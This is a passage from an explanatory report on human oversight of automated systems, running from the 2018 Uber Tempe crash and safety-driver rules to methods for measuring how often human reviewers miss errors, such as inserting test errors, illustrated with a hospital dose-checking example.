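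Uber's best defence is that an employer should be able to rely on an adult to follow a simple rule that protects other people's lives. It gave its drivers at least three weeks of training and punished those it caught breaking the rule. This is a good reason to hold Vasquez responsible for her choice, but a poor basis for a safety barrier, because Uber already had evidence that the rule was not enough. It had dismissed nine drivers, but the next driver still had a phone and an empty road, with nobody checking.

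So Vasquez deserved blame, and she was not a moral crumple zone in the sense of someone blamed for an outcome she could not control. But she was the only one to receive a criminal penalty for a death that Uber had at least as much power to prevent. Although Uber's settlement may have compensated Herzberg's family, it spared the company a public finding on its share of the fault. Twenty months after the crash, another company could still test in Arizona as Uber had, with one person in the car and without applying to the state.

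## Safety-driver practice since the Tempe crash

Arizona let other companies go on testing as Uber had, but Uber took its test cars off public roads in every city the day after the crash. It resumed road testing on December 20, 2018, after an internal and an external review. The NTSB describes what Uber had changed by then.

### Uber's new rules

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
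| People in the car | One | Two |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Route | Several cities, including the Tempe loop | One-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Camera on the driver | Recordings that supervisors rarely watched | Chime after a glance away of several seconds, plus a report to the supervisor |
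| Volvo's automatic braking | Off while the ADS drove | On |
| The ADS's own emergency braking | Held back for one second | Immediate |

After the crash, Uber renamed its operators mission specialists. The one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over when needed, while the other recorded events on a tablet and served as a second lookout. The training course still lasted at least three weeks, but nobody could operate a car without 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, and operators who stayed on had to complete at least 30 more. Uber also wrote a fatigue policy, regularly tested its operators for drugs, and let any employee ask for vehicle testing to stop.

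Uber's revised software could predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a September 2018 version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. Uber was testing its own software, but the old version's main faults were ones that a programmer could find and fix.

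Much of the improvement did not depend on the driver. The Volvo's brakes could engage even if both people in the car were looking elsewhere. Lower speed also helped, because a car at 25 mph takes about 9.5 seconds to travel 350 feet, the distance at which radar first detected Herzberg.

The camera might have helped that night, though not much in the final seconds. Vasquez's final look down began about 6 seconds before impact, so a chime that sounded after 3 seconds would have left her 3 more. She had to brake by about 1.3 seconds before impact to stop in time, so she would have had about 1.7 seconds to look up, notice Herzberg and press the pedal. The report to the supervisor would probably have helped more, because Uber would no longer have had to choose which recordings to watch.

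The new route in Pittsburgh was also duller. Vasquez had driven the Tempe loop 73 times before the crash, and a crew could have driven the Pittsburgh route that many times in about three hours.

Uber's programme did not last long enough to show how well the new rules worked. In May 2019 the company expected to need four to five years to set up a full safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving group to Aurora, another developer.

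### What the NTSB asked for

Uber's reforms applied only to Uber. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, the board's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told the Senate that he remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests. He attributed part of the problem to an old division of labour in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A test car that a computer drives and a person supervises fits neither category well. At that time, 21 states had no rules for such testing, and Arizona was one of the 29 that did.

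NTSB (2019) sent six recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and to Arizona, Uber and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing agencies. The board's later summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, gives closing dates for two of them.

| Recipient | What the NTSB recommended | Status |
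| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | Make every company submit a safety report if it tests on public roads | Open |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the reports, including how companies monitor their operators | Open |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators | Open |
| Arizona | Have experts assess each application before granting a permit | Open |
| Motor vehicle administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge both Arizona measures on them | Closed December 2020 |
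| Uber | Finish the safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

A closed recommendation has not necessarily been fulfilled, because the NTSB also closes those it has given up on. It closed its recommendation to Uber more than three years after the company had sold its self-driving business.

NHTSA declined to require safety reports. NHTSA (2020) replied that its existing invitation to publish them voluntarily was the "best and quickest way" to transparency and safety. It said a requirement would not be appropriate yet because developers had not agreed on how to judge the reports. The Eno Center for Transportation recorded senators' complaint that only 17 of nearly 80 developers testing on public roads had submitted one.

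The agency had a point about the software, since Sumwalt conceded that a standard "vision test" for a self-driving car would be difficult to design. But the NTSB also wanted someone to examine how companies monitored their operators, which requires no new science. An official can ask how many people sit in the car, whether a camera records the driver, who reviews the recordings and whether the factory automatic braking is on. In March 2018, Uber's answers to all of these questions would have been alarming.

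Arizona did less than the NTSB wanted. In October 2018 its governor set up an institute to research automated vehicles and help develop policy recommendations, but the state did not start requiring applications to test them.

### Why a better car can be harder to test

A regulator might expect to relax as the technology improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue against this. They say that a company must count both the faults it expects and how well people will catch faults that come at that rate. As a formula:

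crashes per mile = dangerous faults per mile × the driver's miss rate

Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and an alert driver misses 0.1% of them, so the car crashes once in 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software until it errs once in 10,000 miles, but by then the driver, who has seen almost nothing go wrong, misses 20% of the errors. The car now crashes once in 50,000 miles of testing, twice as often as before, even though the software makes a hundredth as many errors.

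Adding some rows, also with invented miss rates, shows the shape of the problem:

| Miles between faults | Driver's miss rate | Miles between crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 1,100,000 |

Testing gets more dangerous whenever the driver's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the car's fault rate falls. This effect is limited because the miss rate can't exceed 100%. Once the car makes fewer than one error per 100,000 miles, testing is safer than in the first row even if the driver is asleep.

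Koopman (2019), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes five stages:

1. The car fails constantly, and nobody should test it on a public road.
2. It fails fairly often, so the driver expects trouble and stays alert. The main risks are a clumsy response and tiredness.
3. It fails seldom enough for the driver to lose focus but often enough to be dangerous. He calls this the "valley of degraded supervision".
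4. It fails very rarely and detects most of its own failures early enough for even a fairly disengaged driver to take over.
5. It practically never fails, and the driver is there in case that belief is wrong.

At an average of 25 mph, a fault every 100 miles means one about every four hours, or once a shift under Uber's later limit. A fault every 10,000 miles means one every 400 hours, or 100 such shifts, which is nearly five months of work. Mackworth's volunteers missed some signals even when they got twelve in 20 minutes.

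Koopman's curves are also hypothetical, and he claims only that testing can become more dangerous as the automation improves, depending on how steeply the driver's attention falls. It may not always fall steeply enough. In the earlier signal-detection example, the pharmacist's miss rate rose from 51% to 79% when errors became ten times rarer, so fewer errors got through in total. A reviewer who merely wants more evidence before objecting does not create the danger Koopman describes. It requires someone who catches nearly everything at first and then stops looking, as a safety driver does when watching a phone.

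The fourth stage suggests a way to lower the miss rate. Suppose the car that errs every 10,000 miles detects 90% of its faults and warns the driver in time, and the driver then misses only 1% of those. The driver still misses 20% of the rest. The overall miss rate falls from 20% to 2.9%, and the car crashes about once in 345,000 miles instead of once in 50,000. The warning has to come early enough for the driver to act, and Uber's came a fifth of a second before impact.

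Koopman warns that relaxing supervision as a system matures from the second stage to the third would be intuitive but "dangerously incorrect". Uber did roughly this in 2017, when it cut its crews to one person.

Measurements of professional test drivers could show how deep the valley is, but few are public. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) used reports that companies filed in California and found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control. Reaction times lengthened as the cars covered more miles, which they attributed to growing trust. This fits Koopman's argument, but the average covers only takeovers that happened, so it can't be used to calculate how often drivers fail to respond.

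### What the industry asks of its drivers

The most detailed public advice on safety drivers is voluntary and comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. The group published it the same month the NTSB adopted its Tempe report (AVSC, 2019).

The document says a test driver should have three years' driving experience, no serious moving violation in the last three years, and a clean drug test. Interviewers should look for people who are interested in new technology "but not naively confident" in it, and who expect it to fail. Training moves from the classroom to a closed course, where instructors deliberately cause faults, and then to supervised driving on public roads, where the document rules out causing them.

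That prohibition is sensible, but it rules out the most direct way to measure the miss rate. A hospital could slip a wrong dose into a pharmacist's queue and withdraw it before it reached a patient, but nobody can safely make a car swerve at a pedestrian to see whether the driver notices. A company can instead stage faults on a track, where drivers expect them, or use a camera to measure how often drivers look away on the road.

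AVSC bans personal phones for everyone in a car that is driving itself on the road. It recommends monitoring the driver with a camera or other sensor, and either giving warnings in real time or regularly reviewing the recordings. The monitoring equipment should be a mature product, so that the company isn't testing two unproven systems at once.

It advises a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline, with more or fewer breaks depending on conditions. Because there is no "definitive body of research" on test drivers, it refers to existing federal limits for shift length, such as eight or nine hours of flying for airline pilots and 10 or 11 hours of driving for bus and truck drivers. These limits look generous for test drivers, since pilots and truckers have more to do than someone who watches a computer drive, and attention in the clock experiments dropped within the first half hour. Uber's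 four-hour limit was much tighter.

AVSC accepts Koopman's point. It says that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, that companies should account for this when setting working hours, and that monitoring may become more important as the technology matures. But it recommends at least two people in the car "during early-stage testing", when a second person is probably least necessary, and lets companies decide crew size after that. A company that followed this advice could remove the second person just as it entered the valley.

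There is a reasonable case for starting with two people in the car and moving to one later. In early testing, the second person takes notes and watches systems, tasks that would otherwise distract the driver. Later, a second person with nothing to do may stop paying attention too, although their presence might still discourage the driver from picking up a phone.

SAE International (2020) revised J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing*, to include the consortium's advice and raised it from an information report to a recommended practice, which is still voluntary. The revised document also recommends that novices work alongside experienced testers. It covers only drivers inside the vehicle.

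Two other standards play a smaller part. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a maker to argue, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe without a human supervisor. It matters most when a company wants to remove the driver. PAS 1884, from Britain's national standards body, is a 2021 guide for organisations that employ safety operators in trials.

Outsiders have begun to check some of this. According to AVSC, the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited how Argo AI, a developer that has since closed, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. In July 2026, SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) set up an examination that individual test drivers can take. Both help an employer or a regulator screen out bad programmes and unskilled drivers. But the NTSB ruled out Vasquez's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors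 in the crash.

### What the law requires

California, which has the strictest American rules, replaced its earlier regulations on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Cars must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and heavy trucks 500,000.

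California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a permit even for testing with a driver. The applicant must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk, and the department may ask outside experts to review it. This comes close to what the NTSB wanted from Arizona. The test driver must have held a licence for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone in that time, and must have had no drink- or drug-driving conviction for ten years. The company must send the department an outline of its training programme, which must include defensive driving and match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system.

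The sections on test drivers set no crew size and require no camera. Truck drivers must keep to the federal or state limits on working hours and join a drug-testing programme, but drivers of ordinary test cars don't have to do either. Uber could have complied with these sections with one person in the car and recordings that nobody watched. It would still have had to defend that arrangement in its safety case, so much depends on how rigorously the department's reviewers question it.

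The 50,000-mile threshold also provides limited evidence of safety. Driving that far without a crash shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car crashes less than about once in 17,000 miles. Crash records omit faults that a good safety driver corrects in time. California therefore asks for reports of system failures and hard braking as well as collisions, which gives its reviewers more information.

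Arizona's 2018 order required much less. The written statement for tests with nobody in the car had to cover only federal vehicle standards, a safe stop if the system failed, and registration, licensing and insurance. The state had no process for checking the statement.

Britain relies more on guidance. Under its code of practice for trials, a driver or operator, who may be outside the vehicle, should be ready to take control.

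### Out of the driver's seat

Since 2025 debate has shifted from how to keep safety drivers alert to whether anyone needs to sit behind the wheel. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could order the car to stop but had no wheel or pedals. Tesla later put the employee in the driver's seat for trips that used highways. In January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee in the car, and observers saw other Teslas following those cars. Waymo, which has run driverless taxis for years, uses remote staff who respond when a car requests guidance, for instance on how to get round a blocked lane, while the car does the driving.

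California's rules require a safety driver to sit where a person can do all the driving. An employee in an ordinary passenger seat does not count as a safety driver, so a company that wants to test with a monitor there needs a driverless permit. The rules also distinguish between two remote jobs. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time, and needs a permit and a good driving record. A remote assistant gives the car advice or tells it to stop, and needs training and a valid licence.

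What each of them can prevent depends on the time available and on who notices the problem.

| Position | Can do | Crashes they might still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver's seat | Steer and brake at once | Most that become visible a few seconds ahead |
| Front passenger seat | Order a stop | Slower ones, such as a car creeping into a junction |
| Following car | See the test car from behind; order a stop if it has a link | Few ahead of the test car; some after it has stopped |
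| Remote driver | Steer and brake over a network | Those that leave time for the delay, if already watching |
| Remote assistant | Advise or stop the car | Those the car itself reports early |

At Tempe, a driver who was watching as the car came onto the straight would have had about 2.6 seconds before braking became urgent. If a passenger-seat monitor needs one second more to reach a control and for the car to respond, the monitor has 1.6 seconds to see Herzberg, realise that the car has not reacted, and decide. Some people would manage that. At 25 mph the monitor would have much more time, which is an argument for slow routes. A second brake pedal, which driving instructors have used for decades, would save most of that extra second.

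Remote assistance adds a network delay, and a car at 45 mph covers 33 feet in half a second. California requires companies that test without a driver to state the average and longest delay between the car and its remote assistants, and to describe how they tested that the operation can handle those delays.

The larger loss is in the attention each car gets. Suppose one assistant looks after 20 cars and can look at only one at a time. If a car makes an error without noticing it, there is a 5% chance that the assistant is looking at that car, and they would still have to react. So a remote assistant is almost no barrier against the kind of fault that killed Herzberg, where the car did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. California asks companies to explain how they decide the number of assistants on duty, but sets no minimum.

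Remote staff can also respond too late after a crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then misclassified the collision and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Someone in the driver's seat could have kept the car stopped by holding the brake.

Remote staff are more useful for problems that unfold over minutes. Under the 2026 rules, a company running driverless cars must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, direct its fleet out within two minutes. It must also have a remote person who can immobilise a car. These measures can keep a robotaxi away from a fire scene, but a 30-second response is too slow to help someone stepping off a kerb.

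Guidance for remote assistants and remote drivers is newer than for safety drivers. AVSC (2026) published a practice on training remote assistants, and on the human factors that affect their performance, only in August. In one respect, California already requires more for remote drivers than for safety drivers, since companies must describe how they assess and reduce remote drivers' fatigue.

Moving the person also changes who is held responsible for the car. In California, a safety driver must obey the traffic laws even while the computer is driving, although police can now send the manufacturer a notice when a car breaks them in autonomous mode. With no driver on board, the manufacturer is the obvious recipient. In the experiments on blame, people held a supervisor who had some way to step in almost as responsible as someone who was driving. This puts the passenger-seat monitor in the most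 awkward position, because a monitor with a stop button can step in and is in the car when the police arrive, but has far less chance than a driver of preventing the crash.

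## What a human reviewer must satisfy to earn credit

A monitor in the passenger seat of a test car has a stop button but often too little time to use it, so an assessor has to look beyond the button. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for an effective reviewer:

- *Causal power*: the reviewer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
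- *Epistemic access*: the reviewer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- *Self-control*: the reviewer can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the job.
- *Fitting intentions*: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. A reviewer who could not act, know or pay attention therefore deserves neither credit beforehand nor blame afterwards. A reviewer who could do all three but did not care deserves blame and still earns no credit.

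Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge a reviewer needs, because that depends on the setting. An assessor can therefore use their conditions to deny a reviewer credit, but not to calculate how much credit to give.

### Finding out which condition fails

An assessor can check causal power by using it. In the hospital, the assessor can query a test dose and see whether the pump waits. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to work, such as a stop button that does nothing or an objection that the workplace ignores by default. The assessor can also check records. If pharmacists objected to 50 doses last year and the doctors changed five, the pharmacists have little power over the outcome.

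To test for epistemic access, the assessor takes one error and checks whether the reviewer has access to any information that contradicts it. If a clerk records a 20-kilogram child as weighing 44 kilograms, the pharmacist reviewing the dose tool's output sees only the 44, so the condition isn't met and training won't fix it. If the hospital then shows the child's last recorded weight beside the new one, the pharmacist sees 20 next to 44 and has a reason to object.

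Self-control can fail because of the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. An assessor can compare how many problems a reviewer catches in the first and last hours of a shift, and compare the time spent on each case with the time a real check takes. A safety driver whose attention drifts after an hour lacks self-control in this sense. One who starts a television show before setting off seems more likely to have unfitting intentions.

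Intentions are the hardest to observe, so the assessor looks for conflicts of interest and for burdens that discourage objections. A hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and correct the software's unfairness has two goals that may conflict. Requiring reviewers to file a report whenever they overrule the system, but never when they approve its output, can deter them from objecting even when they know the output is wrong. People may also overrule a system just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad motives, but argues that more satisfying work makes good motives more likely.

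### Counting what reviewers miss

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether oversight is effective, as the AI Act requires. An auditor can work through a checklist, which covers points such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has warned the reviewer about over-trusting the system. Or researchers can watch reviewers at work and count how many bad outputs they detect and overrule. A checklist takes less effort but may certify oversight that doesn't work, while a test needs specialists and its results may not apply to another workplace. The paper suggests combining the two, with a test where the checklist leaves doubt. This is too lenient for a safety barrier, because passing a checklist doesn't show how often reviewers miss bad outputs. The checklist is better used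 to reject bad arrangements before testing.

Airports already run such tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require a system that inserts stored X-ray images of guns or bombs into images of real bags, and use it to identify weak screeners. A screener who spots an inserted weapon learns immediately that it was fictitious.

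The hospital can do the same with doses. Suppose it inserts 60 weight errors among 6,000 doses over three weeks, and stops any that a pharmacist approves from reaching a ward. The pharmacists catch 48 and miss 12, a miss rate of 20%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with this result, is wide, from about 11% to 32%.

A hopeful analyst would use the 20% miss rate and credit the pharmacists with cutting these overdoses by a factor of 5. A cautious analyst would use the upper end of the interval, 32%, and credit them with a factor of about 3. Neither could justify the factor of 10 that chemical engineers customarily allow, because the whole interval lies above 10%. Under the cautious rule, the pharmacists would have earned that factor only if they had missed no more than one of the 60.

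The interval also treats the pharmacists as interchangeable. If nine of the 12 misses came from the two people on the night shift, the barrier for a child admitted at night is much weaker than the average suggests.

The hospital must also count how often pharmacists query correct doses, because otherwise a pharmacist who queried every dose would get a perfect score. If the pharmacists queried 120 correct doses during the test, that is 2%, or about 2,000 needless queries in a year of 100,000 doses.

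A test result is valid only for a limited time, and Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether to retest after every software update or change of staff. An update that makes errors rarer can lead reviewers to miss a larger share of them, so an update seems a good reason to retest. Retesting on a fixed schedule is also necessary, because a system can get worse without anyone announcing it.

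### Why the measured figure is probably too good

Inserted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors inserted into psychology papers. The first set of errors was too basic to separate good reviewers from bad. The harder errors included deletions as well as added mistakes, such as removing the sentence that explained how a key measure was calculated. A hospital testing its reviewers could likewise remove a kidney test result from a record instead of only changing numbers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar test that grades each error as subtle, clear or blatant and includes an untouched copy of every paper to catch false alarms. Tests of human reviewers could do both.

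Inserting errors for a test also makes errors more common than usual. If the tool normally gets 1 dose in 1,000 wrong, inserting 60 errors into 6,000 doses raises the rate about elevenfold. In the earlier signal-detection example, the pharmacist missed 79% of errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000 but 51% at 1 in 100, so a test with many inserted errors can make a poor barrier look better than it is. Spreading the 60 errors over 60,000 doses would only double the rate, but the test would take seven months.

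The hospital could instead keep inserting errors indefinitely, which seems to improve detection. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, half or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the added displays helped because they made targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone did not explain the gain. The benefit was largely confined to the kind of target the researchers added most often. A hospital that inserts only weight errors may therefore help its pharmacists detect weight errors but do little to help them detect other kinds.

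People may also try harder when they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people during a search improved their detection overall. All of these effects lower the measured miss rate, which is another reason to use the pessimistic end of the interval.

Auditors may not agree on what counts as an error. Arithmetic can show that a dose is wrong, but Langer and colleagues note that definitions of fairness conflict, so one auditor may accept an insertion that another considers discriminatory. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. The organisation should therefore write down what counts as an error and the pass mark before the test.

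### What the remedies have achieved

One common proposal is to make reviewers decide before they see the system's advice. It helped Green and Chen's participants slightly, and readers in the Swedish screening trial looked at each image before they saw the AI's marks. A harder test went badly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. Half the participants had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer.

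On the last ten recordings, participants missed 42% of the AI's errors. Those who answered before seeing its advice missed 48%, and those who saw the advice immediately missed 35%. The researchers had predicted that answering first would help. It did not, though with 24 people in each group the gap could be chance. The people who answered first did not get worse at judging the recordings by themselves, but they lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI, and ended up changing right answers to wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without being specifically asked, that the AI had got worse.

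The collapse was more abrupt than most real faults, and the last ten recordings also came with mismatched pictures. Still, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found no significant overall gain from three ways of delaying advice either. People who asked for the advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. An answer given before seeing the advice seems to be worth little if the reviewer then defers to that advice.

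The evidence for workload caps is indirect. A pharmacist who needs three minutes for a full check can do 160 in a shift. A break restored Mackworth's volunteers to full performance, and complacency disappeared in Parasuraman's simulator when monitoring was people's only task. With a cap of 160, checking 400 doses takes two and a half pharmacists, a daily staffing cost that an on-screen warning doesn't have.

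Adding a second reader has had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and another in which it did not. The rule for combining the readers' decisions also matters. If each reader misses 20% of errors independently, 4% get through when either can stop a dose and 36% when both must object. With three such readers and a majority vote, about 10% get through. The second reader also needs separate information and shouldn't see the first one's verdict, because otherwise their errors aren't independent and the 4% figure doesn't hold.

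Some designers would send only the uncertain cases to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software uses it, and if it has several, a person picks. On some tasks this was more accurate than letting people choose freely. But the method cannot flag errors the software makes with high confidence. The dose tool calculates correctly from the wrong weight, so the result would not look uncertain and no pharmacist would see the dose.

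Explanations have been the most disappointing form of help for reviewers. The studies Green reviews found that explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust it more when it was wrong. In one experiment, people's trust rose even though the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. *Who Does What?* cites a similar finding that language models' explanations led users to overestimate the models' accuracy. Kasneci and Kasneci want systems to show the exact evidence separately from the system's inferences. For the pharmacist, that would mean showing the two weights and their dates, which are more useful than a paragraph on how the tool calculates doses.

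### Alternatives to a person on every case

If reviewers earn credit for only a factor of 3, an organisation may do better to spend its money elsewhere. The dose tool could reject any weight that has doubled since the last visit, and a machine could stop when a case falls outside its limits. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that AI agents stop by default when it is unclear who issued an instruction. Baum and colleagues argue that a person should set an agent's limits in advance, then inspect its logs afterwards and revise the rules.

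Automatic limits work without anyone's attention, but they catch only the problems somebody foresaw. They can also fail when their data is wrong, as on Air France 447, where the computers dropped their stall protection after the speed readings went wrong. Stopping can be dangerous too, since a pump that halts a heart drug can kill the patient. Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether automation should be able to overrule the pilot. According to Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Airbus allowed this and Boeing did not.

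Green would instead scrutinize the decision to adopt an algorithm at all. A government agency would have to publish a report justifying an algorithm before using it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly decide routine cases alone, while people would decide alone where judgement matters and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, with the algorithm's help only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

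Any human oversight in the plan would also need supporting evidence, first from quick, cheap laboratory experiments with ordinary people and then from experiments with practitioners. Afterwards, the agency would monitor reviewers' overrides for problems such as racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

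Laux favours much of this, but warns that such reports can create an illusion of certainty where people disagree about what a good outcome is. The laboratory stage could also mislead. Allegheny County's hotline workers resisted faulty scores partly because they had heard the call and could open the family's records, and an experiment with short written cases would have removed both advantages. An agency that wants the software will also write the report justifying it, so the proposal relies heavily on the people who approve the report.

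Laux starts from an idea in democratic theory, that citizens can trust institutions which assume officials may fail. He applies it to human oversight through six principles:

- Justify the oversight, ideally with tests of the people who do it.
- Rotate outside auditors, who may otherwise go easy on a client to keep the work.
- Have groups make decisions, so that one biased or corrupt member matters less.
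- Limit each overseeing body's powers, and let other bodies check it.
- Give people ways to appeal and to sue.
- Publish how the oversight works and how well it performs.

He acknowledges that rotation replaces auditors just as they learn the system, and that groups can amplify their members' errors. He also thinks two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgement. That is fair for a vote, but less so for an alarm that either person can raise.

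By Laux's own assessment, every applicable principle helps against bad incentives, but the effect on competence is less certain, and rotation probably reduces it. This is the larger difficulty, because reviewers mostly miss errors for lack of time, attention or independent information, and suspicion of their motives does little about that. The principle of justification would at least require someone to measure the result.

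### The pharmacist's row, rewritten

The dose tool's original log row gave the pharmacist's review a three-grade drop in likelihood, on the evidence of a written procedure and training records. After the 60-error test, the row could read:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard and cause | Tool suggests an overdose because a clerk entered pounds as kilograms |
| Initial risk | Consequence Major, likelihood High: rating 4 |
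| Added control | Pharmacist compares the recorded weight with the last one and can block the dose |
| Conditions | No more than 160 doses a shift; no extra paperwork for a query |
| Evidence | 60 weight errors inserted among 6,000 doses, 48 caught; miss rate 20% (95% interval 11% to 32%); 2% of correct doses queried |
| Credit | A factor of 3, entered as one grade of likelihood |
| Remaining risk | Consequence Major, likelihood Medium: rating 3; not accepted until software checks the weight |
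| Credit expires | After six months, after any update to the tool, or if the insertions stop |
| Who answers if it fails | Chief executive for accepting the remaining risk; clinical safety officer for the conditions and tests; toolmaker for the weight field; pharmacist only for skipping a check there was time to do |

Changing the likelihood by a single grade is a judgement, because the matrix describes likelihood in words, but a factor of 3 could hardly justify a larger change. At a rating of 3, the hospital may accept the risk only if reducing it further is impractical. A software check on the weight is cheap, so the hospital must now buy one, although the old row made it look unnecessary. Once the check is running, the hospital should test the pharmacist only with errors that get past it, because those are the ones left for the pharmacist to catch.

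*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the AI Act's oversight duties begin in December 2027, only contracts will settle whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. A hospital's contract could require the toolmaker to supply the test errors and a safe way to withdraw them.

Naming people in advance could simply give investigators someone to blame. Dividing responsibility according to what each person controls, as the last field does, guards against that. Green would reduce front-line staff's accountability where nobody could reasonably expect them to do the job, but would not make them immune. An inquiry into a child's death would have found a pharmacist's approval and a likelihood of "Very Low" under the old row. With the new row, it would also find that the hospital knew its pharmacists might miss a third of these errors, and who had accepted that.
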